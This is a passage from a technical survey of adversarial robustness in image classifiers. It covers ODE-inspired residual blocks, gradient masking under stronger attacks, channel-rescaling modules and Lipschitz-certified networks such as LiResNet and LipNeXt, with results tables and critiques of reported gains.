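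Li and colleagues started from the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.25% clean and 45.84% PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10. The better of their two dilated versions had 86.23% and 53.43%, with about 10% more weights and computation. PGD accuracy was thus 7.6 points higher and clean accuracy 1.0 lower, but the baseline figures come from the published network, so differences in training could account for part of the improvement. Rice and colleagues gained about as much robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 just by stopping adversarial training early. When Li and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with and without dilation on Tiny ImageNet, using the same training methods for both, dilation raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points and clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0.

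They also report that their dilated network resists two of AutoAttack's four attacks much better than the TRADES network does. They give the TRADES network 43.10% accuracy under one of these attacks, but Boxi Wu and colleagues report 53.08% for the same published network under the full AutoAttack. Accuracy under the full set can't be higher than accuracy under any one of its attacks, so the 43.10% must be a mistake. The dilated network has 50.45% accuracy under that attack, so its full AutoAttack accuracy is at most 50.45%. It is therefore less robust than the TRADES network and has 1.3 points more clean accuracy, a difference that a change in $\beta$ might also produce.

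Newer searches use other measures of robustness. *HERCULES* lists REASON, which scores candidates without running a particular attack, and WsrNAS, which looks for robustness at many perturbation limits. *NERO-Net* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to design robust convolutional networks. Researchers have published a benchmark with the clean and robust accuracies of adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a fixed collection of small architectures. The benchmark lets them compare search methods on the same candidates with the same training.

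## Modified skip connections and added modules, retested with stronger attacks

Scaling rules and automated searches mostly rearrange standard parts. Other researchers have changed the skip connections or inserted small modules into a standard network. Several of these changes seemed to improve robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, sometimes without adversarial training, but many of the gains disappeared under stronger attacks.

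The new shortcuts come from a comparison with differential equations. An equation of the form $dx/dt = f(x,t)$ gives the rate at which a state $x$ changes over time. The explicit Euler method follows it approximately, taking repeated steps of size $h$ in the current direction:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,f_n(x_n)$$

With $h=1$, this is the formula for a residual block. A residual network therefore resembles a rough simulation in which the image is the starting state and depth corresponds to time. An attack changes the starting state, and the theory of numerical methods describes when such a change grows.

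### How a step changes a perturbation

Take the linear equation $dx/dt = -\lambda x$, whose solutions all decay to zero. Two nearby starting points should come together, so a perturbation should disappear. An explicit Euler step multiplies it by $1-h\lambda$. The implicit Euler method uses the direction at the end of the step instead, $x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,f(x_{n+1})$, which in this case divides the perturbation by $1+h\lambda$. If $h\lambda = 2.5$, ten steps multiply it by

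$$\text{explicit: } (1-2.5)^{10} \approx 58 \qquad\qquad \text{implicit: } \left(\tfrac{1}{3.5}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0000036$$

The explicit steps overshoot zero by more each time and magnify the perturbation 58 times. The implicit steps shrink it to about 4 millionths.

Explicit steps are stable here only if $h\lambda$ lies between 0 and 2. *IM-BERT* (2025), which applies the idea to a language model, contrasts this with the implicit method, which is stable at any step size. For more general equations, *IMEXnet* (2019) also requires that no eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of $f$, have a positive real part. This excludes equations that themselves move nearby states apart, which a classifier may need to do to separate similar classes. Implicit steps also take a lot of computation, because each one requires solving an equation for $x_{n+1}$. *IMEXnet* reduces the computation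 by treating only a linear part of the block implicitly.

Damping shrinks the differences between classes as well as the perturbations. If two classes start 1 unit apart in the linear example, ten implicit steps leave them 4 millionths of a unit apart. The last layer could scale everything back up, but that would enlarge the perturbation equally. The ratio of class separation to perturbation stays the same, so damping doesn't help in this example. A real network benefits only if it damps the directions an attacker uses more than the directions that separate classes. Where it damps both, it may lose clean accuracy.

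### Smaller steps and weaker shortcuts

*Towards Robust ResNet* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) keeps the explicit step but multiplies every block's output by $h=0.1$. In the linear example, this lowers $h\lambda$ from 2.5 to 0.25, so ten steps shrink a perturbation to 6% of its size. For real networks, the paper proves that input noise of size $\epsilon$ grows to at most $\epsilon + hDW$ after $D$ blocks, where $W$ bounds how much the noise can change any one block's output. A 218-layer network has 108 blocks, so the smaller step reduces the second term from $108W$ to $10.8W$.

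This reduction assumes that $W$ stays the same. If a block ends with batch normalisation, the normalisation layer's learned scale can grow tenfold during training and cancel the smaller step. The bound is also loose for small perturbations, since its second term doesn't shrink with $\epsilon$.

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 training images and measured accuracy on clean test images, without running any attacks. Accuracy was higher with $h=0.1$ than with $h=1$ at every noise level. The best value was near 0.1 for networks of 110 and 218 layers, while $h=0.001$ lowered accuracy. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that residual networks with $h$ at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 had no obvious robustness under attack. At $10^{-8}$ and below, the networks were hard to train and had low clean accuracy.

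A related design weakens the shortcut instead of the block. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpolation between Residual and Non-Residual Networks*, added a damping term to the differential equation, which leads to the block

$$x_{n+1} = (1-\kappa_n)\,x_n + f_n(x_n)$$

Training adjusts each $\kappa_n$ but can't make it negative. A value of 0 gives a residual block, and a value of 1 removes the shortcut. The table compares normally trained networks with and without damping on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under noise is the average over four kinds of random noise.

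| Network | Clean (%) | Clean, damped (%) | Noise (%) | Noise, damped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 93.58 | 92.28 | 53.70 | 72.67 |
| ResNet-164 | 94.46 | 92.69 | 56.51 | 72.05 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 96.35 | 96.48 | 51.13 | 52.25 |

In the two ResNets, damping lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 and 1.8 points and raises accuracy under noise by 16 to 19 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowers their clean accuracy by 2.2 and 3.1 points. These losses fit the idea that damping also shrinks differences between classes.

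ResNeXt-29 neither loses nor gains much, possibly because it is shallow. Zonghan Yang and colleagues started $\kappa$ at 0.2 or slightly more in both ResNet-110 and ResNeXt-29. If it stayed at 0.2, the shortcuts through the 18 blocks of a ResNet-110 stage would pass on $0.8^{18}$, or 2%, of the stage's input, while those through the three blocks of a ResNeXt-29 stage would pass on 51%. Gains under random noise don't imply gains under adversarial attack, but Yang's group reports both.

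### Implicit skip connections

Li, He and Lin (2020), in *Implicit Euler Skip Connections*, approximated the implicit step inside each block. The block first computes its ordinary output, $x = x_{\text{in}} + f(x_{\text{in}})$. It then measures how far this output is from satisfying the implicit equation,

$$r(x) = \|x - x_{\text{in}} - f(x)\|^2$$

and moves $x$ down the gradient of $r$ one or more times. The extra steps use the block's existing weights. With $K$ of them, training takes about $K+1$ times as much computation.

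Their theory compares two conditions on the block's Jacobian $J$. An ordinary residual block can't magnify a small perturbation if $I+J$ lengthens no vector. An exact implicit block can't magnify one if $I-J$ shortens no vector. The implicit condition holds whenever the ordinary one does, because $I-J = 2I-(I+J)$. The term $2I$ doubles a vector, and subtracting $I+J$ can remove at most the vector's original length. The implicit condition can also hold when the ordinary one fails. With $J=-2.5$, as in the linear example, $I+J$ makes a vector 1.5 times as long and $I-J$ makes it 3.5 times as long, so only the implicit block is stable. Mingjie Li and colleagues conclude that implicit networks are more likely to be stable, provided that both kinds of network have similarly distributed Jacobians. Training may not produce this similarity.

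One gradient step can also be far from an exact implicit step. In the linear example, the exact step multiplies a perturbation by 0.29. A gradient step from the explicit result of −1.5 gives 0.69 at step size 0.05 but overshoots to 2.9 at step size 0.1. The experiments used both sizes, so their results matter more than the theorem. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks with one gradient step per block, attacked with PGD-20 at 8/255. The ResNets have a quarter of their usual channels.

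| Network | Training | Clean (%) | Clean, implicit (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-20, implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 80.12 | 80.14 | 39.89 | 40.91 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 82.41 | 82.50 | 42.67 | 43.89 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 83.83 | 84.49 | 44.07 | 45.31 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.95 | 85.62 | 55.50 | 58.06 |

Clean accuracy does not fall in any of the four networks, and robust accuracy rises by 1.0 to 2.6 points. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra depth alone. When Li's group made ResNet-34 deeper by applying the same weights twice, PGD-20 accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the implicit version. The WRN-34-10 comparison is less controlled because the implicit network has about 5% more weights in the shortcuts that change the shape of the feature maps.

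When the attack ran for 100 PGD steps instead of 20, the gain grew slightly, with accuracy falling to 53.95% for WRN-34-10 and 57.01% for its implicit version. Li and colleagues also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner, but it was too weak to add much because it left the ordinary network at 61.62%, well above its accuracy under PGD.

Li and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which would be a useful test here because the block's output can jump. The gradient of $r$ depends on the slope of $f$, which jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so the output can jump there too. Gradients give no information about what lies beyond a jump. Li and colleagues say their method would fit ResNeXt but give no ResNeXt results.

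Kim and colleagues (2020) used a more elaborate family of explicit steps in *Robust Neural Networks Inspired by Strong Stability Preserving Runge-Kutta Methods*. They report better robustness both without any defence and with adversarial training.

### Stabilised neural ODEs

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) replaces a stack of blocks with one learned equation, which a numerical solver integrates over a fixed time. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) found such classifiers more robust than ordinary convolutional networks. It then proposed TisODE, which keeps the equation the same at all times and penalises changes in the state after the final time.

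Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, describe TisODE as weak under PGD and tried to build stability into the equation. Their block tracks two states, $x$ and $z$, and uses the same weights in both directions with opposite signs. Without the nonlinear functions, it reads

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -W^{\top} z \qquad\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = W x$$

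The solution rotates the pair $(x,z)$ without changing its length. Perturbations can't grow and differences between classes don't shrink, so the design avoids the problem that damping causes. For the full nonlinear block, Yifei Huang and colleagues prove that a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the solver runs.

They used the block in two normally trained networks on CIFAR-10. SONet uses it throughout, while SOBlock is a 10-layer residual network with one such block in place of its first convolution. The table compares them with the same residual network trained with TRADES. All attacks use a limit of 0.031.

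| Attack | SONet (%) | SOBlock (%) | ResNet-10, TRADES β = 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36 | 91.57 | 76.29 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62 | 62.35 | 45.24 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25 | 55.43 | 44.70 |
| CW | 11.20 | 0 | 39.77 |
| SPSA | 15.10 | 11.68 | 65.97 |

SOBlock is 15 points more accurate than the TRADES network on clean images and 17 points more accurate under PGD-20, but it does worse under the attacks in the last two rows, CW and SPSA. CW, which uses Carlini and Wagner's loss instead of cross-entropy, reduces SOBlock's accuracy to zero. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients, but estimates how to change the image from the network's outputs on random nearby images. This normally makes it weaker than PGD, as it is against the TRADES network.

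SOBlock's accuracy under PGD-20 seems to come from its solver. In a larger version based on WRN-34-10, a solver that adapts its step size gave 94.22% clean accuracy and 71.20% under PGD-20, while two fixed-step solvers gave zero under PGD-20. An ordinary neural ODE without the stabilised weights reached 42.69% under PGD-20 with an adaptive solver and zero with a fixed-step one. An adaptive solver sets its steps according to its estimated error on each image, and Huang and colleagues argue that this disturbs the gradients PGD relies on.

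The details of this explanation are less certain than the failure itself. If loose error control disturbed the gradients, tightening it should leave the network vulnerable to attack, but making the tolerance 100 times tighter only lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 71.20% to 63.87%. Each solver was also tested on a separately trained network. Changing the solver while keeping the trained weights would test the explanation more directly.

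The stability theorem is correct, but it covers only the exact solution of the equation, and numerical steps can still magnify perturbations. For a pure rotation at a rate of 1, each explicit Euler step of size 1 lengthens the state by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so ten steps magnify a perturbation 32 times. In SOBlock, the theorem also covers only the first layer, and the ordinary layers after it can magnify any perturbation it passes on.

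### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

SOBlock is a clear case of gradient masking: its gradients mislead PGD. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), where they broke several published defences that had looked strong. They and later researchers recommend checking for warning signs such as these:

- An attack without gradients, or one prepared on a different network, succeeds more often than a direct gradient attack. A direct attacker knows more, so the gradient attack must have failed.
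- Changing the attack's loss or adding steps lowers accuracy sharply. SONet lost 37 points between 20 and 1,000 steps, while the TRADES network lost half a point.
- Accuracy stays high when the perturbation limit is so large that an attacker could change almost anything.
- A normally trained network appears as robust as an adversarially trained one.

None of these signs proves masking, and a network can also pass the checks because the tester tried too few attacks. An adaptive attack is more reliable. The tester designs it for the particular defence, for example by replacing a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth substitute. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues built such attacks for a series of recent defences. They found that most were much less robust than reported, even though many of the original papers had included their own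 adaptive attacks.

One of those defences was the k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation function, which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer has values 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, and $k=1$, the output is 0.51, 0, 0. The gradient for the middle value is zero because that value has no effect on the output. But if an attacker raises it by 0.02, the output jumps to 0, 0.52, 0. PGD chooses its steps from the gradient, which doesn't reflect this jump. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite k-WTA as an example of a defence that later testing found to rely on this effect. They designed their own module to be differentiable for that reason.

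### Modules that rescale channels

Squeeze-and-excitation learns channel weights for general accuracy, while some later modules choose them to resist attacks. Two of these, CAS and CIFS, suppress channels that contribute to errors on a particular image. CIFS is based on a comparison of clean and attacked images. Attacks raised the activity of channels that count against the true class and lowered the activity of channels that support it, and adversarial training partly reversed both effects. CIFS imitates this reversal by multiplying each channel according to its relevance to the class. The true class is unknown at test time, so CIFS estimates relevance from a preliminary prediction, which an attacker can also target.

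Gonçalves and colleagues compared these modules with newer ones, including their own, A3, in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FSR separates features into robust and non-robust parts and tries to repair the non-robust ones. FPCM adjusts the balance between fine and coarse patterns in the feature maps, because perturbations often consist of fine patterns.

| Module | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Change in clean (points) | Change under AutoAttack (points) |
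|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 | | |
| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 43.40 | −2.59 | −0.88 |
| CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 | 43.65 | −4.42 | −0.63 |
| FSR | 82.78 | 51.45 | 45.92 | −2.26 | +1.64 |
| FPCM | 85.51 | 49.92 | 46.14 | +0.47 | +1.86 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 | −0.67 | +3.00 |

CAS and CIFS raise accuracy under PGD but lower both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, so on this evidence they make the network worse. FSR keeps most of its gain, but it lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points while raising robustness by only 1.6. In the TRADES experiments, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 in a ResNet-18 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 3.5, which is a better trade-off and needs no added module.

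FPCM improves clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, and its gain is larger under AutoAttack than under PGD. Gradient masking would produce the opposite pattern. On CIFAR-100, FPCM adds 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 3.0 points under AutoAttack. RobustResBlock keeps most of its PGD gain under AutoAttack without losing clean accuracy. The changes that best kept their gains under stronger attacks were made to adversarially trained networks and had fairly modest PGD gains.

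A3 combines a substantial gain with a warning sign. It adds 9.5 points under PGD-20 but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so about two thirds of the apparent gain disappears. The module learns a mask $m$ that selects some channels and computes the factor

$$f_m = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

where $s_1$ is the total activity of all channels and $s_2$ the activity of the selected ones. It multiplies selected channels by $1-f_m$ and the others by $f_m$. If $s_1=1000$ and $s_2=100$, then $f_m$ is 0.67, so the selected channels keep a third of their strength and the others two thirds. During training, the module also produces an amplified version, with the factors $1+f_m$ and $2-f_m$. Two extra loss terms use this version as a bad example: the attenuated network should make smaller errors than the amplified one, and its logits on attacked images should resemble its logits on clean images more than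 the amplified ones.

The comparison of logits on clean and attacked images resembles the TRADES penalty, which the baseline in the table lacks, so some of A3's gain could come from the loss rather than the module. Gonçalves and colleagues report that A3 also helps networks trained with TRADES, so the loss is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A3 lowers clean accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. The mask involves random noise, at least in training. If any remains at test time, an attack should average over it.

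### MeanSparse and distance-based classifiers

MeanSparse, from Amini and colleagues, changes a network after adversarial training by replacing any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.05, a perturbation that moves a value from 0.53 to 0.49 has no effect, since both become 0.50. But a perturbation that moves a value from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the output from 0.50 to 0.56, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.06. The gradient is zero for values within the threshold, and the output jumps at the threshold, much as in k-WTA.

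MeanSparse barely lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel lists WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse at 93.60%, compared with 93.68% for the original network on RobustBench. The stronger attack cut the modified network's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the original's 73.71%. The measured gain in robustness has therefore disappeared for that network, although MeanSparse may still help in others.

The nearest-prototype classifier that Wang added to the same network causes a larger drop in clean accuracy, 1.8 points. Wang argues that an ordinary last layer responds too strongly to changes in the features. That layer scores a class by multiplying the feature vector by the class's weights, value by value, and adding up the results. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average angle between a feature vector and the weights of its own class was 66.8 degrees. At that angle, a change one tenth as long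 as the feature vector can alter the score by 25%. For a network trained with a distance-based last layer, the average angle was 74.3 degrees. If the prototype is as long as the feature vector, the same change alters the distance between them by at most 8%. Wang argues that this lower sensitivity protects against attacks but also makes it harder to tell similar classes apart.

A relative change in one score doesn't decide the classification, however. What matters is which score is best, and for fixed prototypes $w_1$ and $w_2$, a feature vector $z$ is closer to $w_1$ exactly when

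$$2\,z\cdot(w_1-w_2) > \|w_1\|^2 - \|w_2\|^2$$

This is a linear rule, like an ordinary last layer's, so measuring distance can't make decisions more stable by itself, although training with distances may produce different features. Wang also reports that a normally trained ResNet-34 with a distance-based classifier kept high accuracy under a small perturbation that made the ordinary version's accuracy collapse. Robustness without adversarial training is one of the warning signs, and the test used only a gradient attack. The full method also hides useful gradients, so Wang prepared attacks on several substitute networks, including one with the original last layer.

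### A training method that disrupts gradients

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, credit disrupted gradients for their results. They changed the training and kept the architecture, but the same warning signs apply. Their network picks a class for each image, choosing at random half of the time, and receives a reward if the choice is right. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a six-layer convolutional network. "Transferred" images come from a PGD attack on the normally trained network with adversarial training and are then used to test the other networks.

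| Attack | Normal (%) | Reward (%) | Normal, adversarial (%) | Reward, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74 | 88.50 | 90.11 | 87.63 |
| Direct PGD | 5.00 | 55.77 | 4.96 | 48.63 |
| Transferred PGD | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.74 | 22.56 |
| Square Attack | 11.60 | 11.96 | 19.55 | 32.41 |

Reward training lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and appears to raise robustness by 51 points. The robustness gain is already doubtful because Zou and colleagues used an l2 perturbation limit of 7, fourteen times the usual 0.5, which would allow a change of about 32/255 to every value in the image. Transferred adversarial images also reduce the reward-trained network's accuracy to 7.92%, far below its 55.77% under direct PGD, and under Square Attack its accuracy is almost the same as a normally trained network's.

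Zou and colleagues measured how PGD fails after reward training. In the normally trained network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After reward training, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the last, and the gradients were about six times smaller. The researchers acknowledge that adversarial images remain and that reward training alone is not a sufficient defence.

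They have more confidence in combining reward training with adversarial training, and some of that gain does survive stronger attacks. Under Square Attack, the combination beats ordinary adversarial training by 12.9 points, and its clean accuracy in the same set of tests was only 0.7 points lower, at 86.29%. But the transferred images cut its accuracy to 22.56%, less than half its accuracy under direct PGD, so its gradients still mislead the direct attack. The reward-trained networks were also trained for 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for the others. Training both for the same number of epochs, and counting an image as robust only if it survives every direct and transferred attack, would show how much of the 12.9 points comes from the reward.

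## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Some researchers limit a network's Lipschitz constant so that they can prove its robustness image by image, without depending on the strength of an attack.

### The margin certificate

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, with distances measured in l2. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes its list of logits by a vector $d$ no longer than $L\|\delta\|$. Let the margin $M$ be the highest logit minus the second highest. To change the answer, some other class $j$ has to catch up with the predicted class $y$, so $d_j - d_y$ must be at least $M$. For a vector of fixed length, this difference is largest when one logit rises and the other falls by the same amount, and it then equals $\sqrt2$ times the length:

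$$M \;\le\; d_j - d_y \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|d\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|$$

No perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt2 L)$ can therefore change the prediction. With a margin of $M=0.4$ and $L=1$, this radius is 0.283. The usual test radius of 36/255, or 0.141, requires a margin of 0.2.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial on these networks, *Lipschitz Thinking*, that the certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction. A certificate proves that the prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate covering the stated radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

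A large margin guarantees robustness only if $L$ is known and small. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant is at most 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Why residual blocks are awkward

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz. Adding a shortcut can raise the constant. If $g$ has constant 1, $g(x)$ can change by as much as $x$ does. When both change in the same direction, as they do when $g(x)=x$, the block $x+g(x)$ doubles the change. The bound is therefore 2 for one block, 4 for two and 4,096 for the 12 blocks of WRN-28-10. With $L=4{,}096$, a margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of only 0.00007.

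The true constant is probably much smaller. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that the bound is exact only if the two changes line up, and directions in high-dimensional spaces are usually close to perpendicular. If the two changes were exactly perpendicular in every block, 12 blocks would magnify a change by at most $\sqrt2^{12}$, or 64. But a certificate has to cover the worst case, so it can't depend on the changes being close to perpendicular.

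### Averages, rotations and linear blocks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, replaced the sum with a weighted average:

$$\text{output} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,g(x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If $g$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the block. This keeps the bound from growing but doesn't make it tighter. With $\alpha=0.5$, the output is half that of an ordinary residual block. If the changes in the block's input and in $g$'s output are perpendicular, 12 such blocks shrink a difference between images by a factor of 64, and the margins may shrink too.

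Orthogonal layers avoid this shrinkage because they rotate or reflect their input without changing any length. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal than ordinary weight matrices. Many methods use a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate channel matrix at each frequency, and make each of those matrices orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, construct the matrices from an unrestricted matrix $V$:

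$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

If $V$ is the single column $(1,1)$, $W$ swaps two values and reverses their signs. It turns $(3,4)$ into $(-4,-3)$, and both have length 5. These networks also use MaxMin instead of ReLU. MaxMin sorts the values in pairs and keeps them all, whereas ReLU maps both −1 and −3 to 0, erasing the difference between them.

A plain stack of orthogonal layers has no sums, but it also lacks the shortcuts that make deep networks easier to train. The LiResNet of Hu, Zou and colleagues keeps the shortcut and moves the nonlinear function outside the block:

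$$\text{output} = x + \mathrm{Conv}(x)$$

Adding a convolution's input to its output is equivalent to applying a single convolution, the original with 1 added to the central weight connecting each channel to itself. The block's Lipschitz constant can therefore be estimated directly, without adding bounds for the two terms. If the convolution multiplies a value by −0.5, adding the bounds gives 1.5, but the block multiplies the value by 0.5.

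A nonlinear block can also have an exact bound if its two parts are designed together. For a single number, the convex potential layer (CPL) can take the form $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-|x|$. Adding the separate bounds of the two terms gives 3, but the slope is never steeper than 1.

Hu, Zou and colleagues tested the effect of the block by training three kinds of network with the same loss and 256 channels. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.

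| Blocks | No shortcuts (%) | Ordinary residual (%) | LiResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |

The ordinary residual networks trained reliably at every depth but scored 5 to 6.5 points below LiResNet. A loose bound would produce this gap, because to get a certificate, training has to make the network smoother than it needs to be. Even LiResNet benefits little from depth, gaining 1.1 points with three times as many blocks.

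A certificate also depends on calculating the Lipschitz constant correctly. LiResNet uses the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in an earlier certifier from the same line of research. In one demonstration, that certifier certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although attacks found adversarial examples within the certified radius.

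### From Parseval networks to LipNeXt

The first results suggested that limiting the Lipschitz constant needn't lower clean accuracy. Cisse and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with averaged shortcuts and moved its weight matrices closer to orthogonal after every training step. Clean accuracy rose from 95.63% to 96.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.70% to 80.72% on CIFAR-100. Under a one-step attack with perturbations whose norm was about a hundredth of the image's, accuracy rose from 76.62% to 81.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.62% to 55.41% on CIFAR-100.

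But the matrices were only approximately orthogonal, and Cisse and colleagues reported no certified accuracy. Accuracy under a one-step attack is also weak evidence of robustness. The table shows that networks with certificates had much lower clean accuracy. BCOP is an early orthogonal convolution, and certified accuracy is again measured at a radius of 36/255.

| Network | Training images | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 certified (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 certified (%) |
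|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP, 2019 | CIFAR only | 75.1 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 31.7 |
| CPL, 2022 | CIFAR only | 78.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 33.4 |
| LiResNet, 2023 | CIFAR only | 81.3 | 66.9 | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| BRONet, 2025 | CIFAR only | 81.6 | 70.6 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| LiResNet, 2023 | with synthetic | 82.1 | 70.1 | 55.5 | 41.5 |
| BRONet, 2025 | with synthetic | 87.2 | 78.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
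| LipNeXt, 2026 | with synthetic | 92.7 | 81.7 | 63.6 | 55.2 |

Lai and colleagues built BRONet from their orthogonal layer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) present a network of the same name that has no convolutions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position and applies that matrix's transpose. Without the shift, the two matrices would cancel and these steps would leave the input unchanged, as a shortcut does, but without the addition that loosens the bound. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix and a simple activation function.

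Clean and certified accuracy have mostly risen together over these years, but the last CIFAR-100 figure, LipNeXt's 55.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, looks a little high. LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls by 8.4 points between radius 0 and 36/255, then by 16.0 points over the next 36/255. In the version half that size, the two drops are more even, at 10.9 and 12.7 points.

### The cost next to adversarial training

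The fairest comparison is with adversarially trained networks under the l2 threat model, where perturbations are usually limited to 0.5. The 20 such networks in Bunzel's survey average 91.79% clean and 76.36% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best LipNeXt has about the same clean accuracy, 92.7%, but its certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42. Some of this 20-point difference arises because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt at 0.5 would show how much of the difference this explains.

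LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 3.3 points below the 96.0% of a normally trained WRN-28-10 when it trains with synthetic images, and 11.0 points below without them. Bunzel's l2 networks lose 4.0 points on average against exactly matched architectures, so the 3.3-point loss of LipNeXt, the best certified network, is no longer unusually large. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt is 17 points below WRN-28-10's 80.75%, even with synthetic images.

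These gaps reflect both the architecture and the training for robustness. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) came closer to separating the two effects by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture and changing only the loss function. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. The architecture can therefore account for only a few points of lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and most of the drop in earlier certified networks probably came from training for large margins.

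### Is the loss function to blame?

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that a 1-Lipschitz network can fit any decision boundary. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing all its logits by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz function that assigns each image the same class as the original network. The limit restricts how steeply the scores change but doesn't restrict where the boundary lies. The paper demonstrates this with a 1-Lipschitz network that reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

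One proposed reason for the low clean accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks is a hidden setting in the cross-entropy loss, a factor $\tau$ that multiplies the network's scores. Most software sets it to 1. An ordinary network can make up for a small $\tau$ by enlarging its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't.

Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one image has a score of 0.4 on the correct side and another has 0.4 on the wrong side. With $\tau=1$, the images affect the weight updates with relative strengths of 0.40 and 0.60, so enlarging a margin that is already adequate counts two-thirds as much as correcting a mistake. With $\tau=20$, the strengths are 0.0003 and 0.9997, so nearly all of the update goes towards correcting the mistake. A large $\tau$ therefore favours clean accuracy, and a small one favours large margins. With suitable settings, a network of only 0.4 million weights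 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. By varying the settings, Béthune and colleagues traced a trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the constraint alone doesn't force clean accuracy down. It doesn't show that one network can have both high clean and high certified accuracy, because dividing the logits by $L$ also divides every margin by $L$, so the rescaled network is no easier to certify than the original. The measured separation between CIFAR classes suggests that a classifier with both may exist, but training would still have to produce it.

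### Capacity and data

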